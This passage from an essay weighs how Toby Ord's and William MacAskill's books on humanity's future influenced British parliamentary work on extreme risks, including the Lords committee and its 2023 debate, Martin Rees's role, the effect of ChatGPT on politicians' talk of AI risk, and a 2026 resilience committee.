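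When the Lords debated the report in January 2023, speakers credited Rees. The minister replying for the government said that Rees had "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" it (House of Lords, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023). A committee member recalled that Rees's book *On the Future* had encouraged him to join (House of Lords, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). The member had hoped that the committee would deal with existential risks from new technologies such as AI, but found that the government rarely thought more than two years ahead.

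This is the most direct evidence that a popular book about humanity's future affected official work in Britain, though neither Ord nor MacAskill wrote that book. It also suggests how *The Precipice* might have affected people who never mentioned it, by persuading someone to volunteer for a committee or ask a different question. Such effects could be important, but outsiders can rarely detect them.

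The Cambridge centre's role weakens the case for crediting Ord but doesn't refute it, because the two groups often worked together. Cambridge researchers helped write *Future Proof*, and two of the centre's affiliates wrote the paper that Ord attached to his evidence. It makes more sense to credit a network of British researchers with putting existential risk before Parliament than to divide the credit among its members. MacAskill judges an event's historical importance by how much of the outcome depended on it. By that test, *The Precipice* probably made little difference to the Lords inquiry, since Rees would have sat on the committee and his colleagues would have testified even if Ord had written nothing. Johnson's metaphor of humanity as an adolescent, which mattered much less than the inquiry, depended much more on Ord.

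### MacAskill's book and the arrival of ChatGPT

*What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022, five months after the government replied to the Lords, so the only one of these British documents it could have influenced is the 2023 debate. Ord's second UN essay did not depend on it either, because he had been writing about existential security since 2020. Comparing the two books' influence is a little unfair to MacAskill, because his came out after the period when Covid-19 had made governments most receptive.

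The two books also differ in how easily officials can use them. Ord's table lists hazards with their likelihoods and consequences, as a national risk register does. An official who disagrees with his numbers can still put them into a familiar format, assign each danger to a department and ask what it would cost to reduce. No department is obviously responsible for preventing the lock-in of wrong values that MacAskill warns about. His advice on particular threats, such as pandemics and war, is closer to ordinary government business, but Ord and many others had already offered similar advice.

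ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and let millions of people, including ministers, try a capable AI system themselves. In 2023, prominent researchers and company executives signed open letters warning of AI's dangers, and one letter compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Politicians who spoke about existential risk from AI after that could have picked up the idea from the news. Their statements are therefore much weaker evidence of either book's influence than Mordaunt's in July 2021, when few politicians had any other reason to mention humanity's prospects against AI.

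The House of Lords returned to the subject on 27 January 2026, when it appointed a Committee on National Resilience, which is due to report by 30 November. According to the Hazards Forum (2026), the inquiry covers the threats Britain faces, how risks in different countries and periods are connected, and what everyone in society can do to prepare, all of which also concerned the 2021 committee. The forum's summary does not mention extinction. In its call for evidence, the new committee asked about "strategic gaps", which its predecessor had proposed an office to find more than four years earlier.
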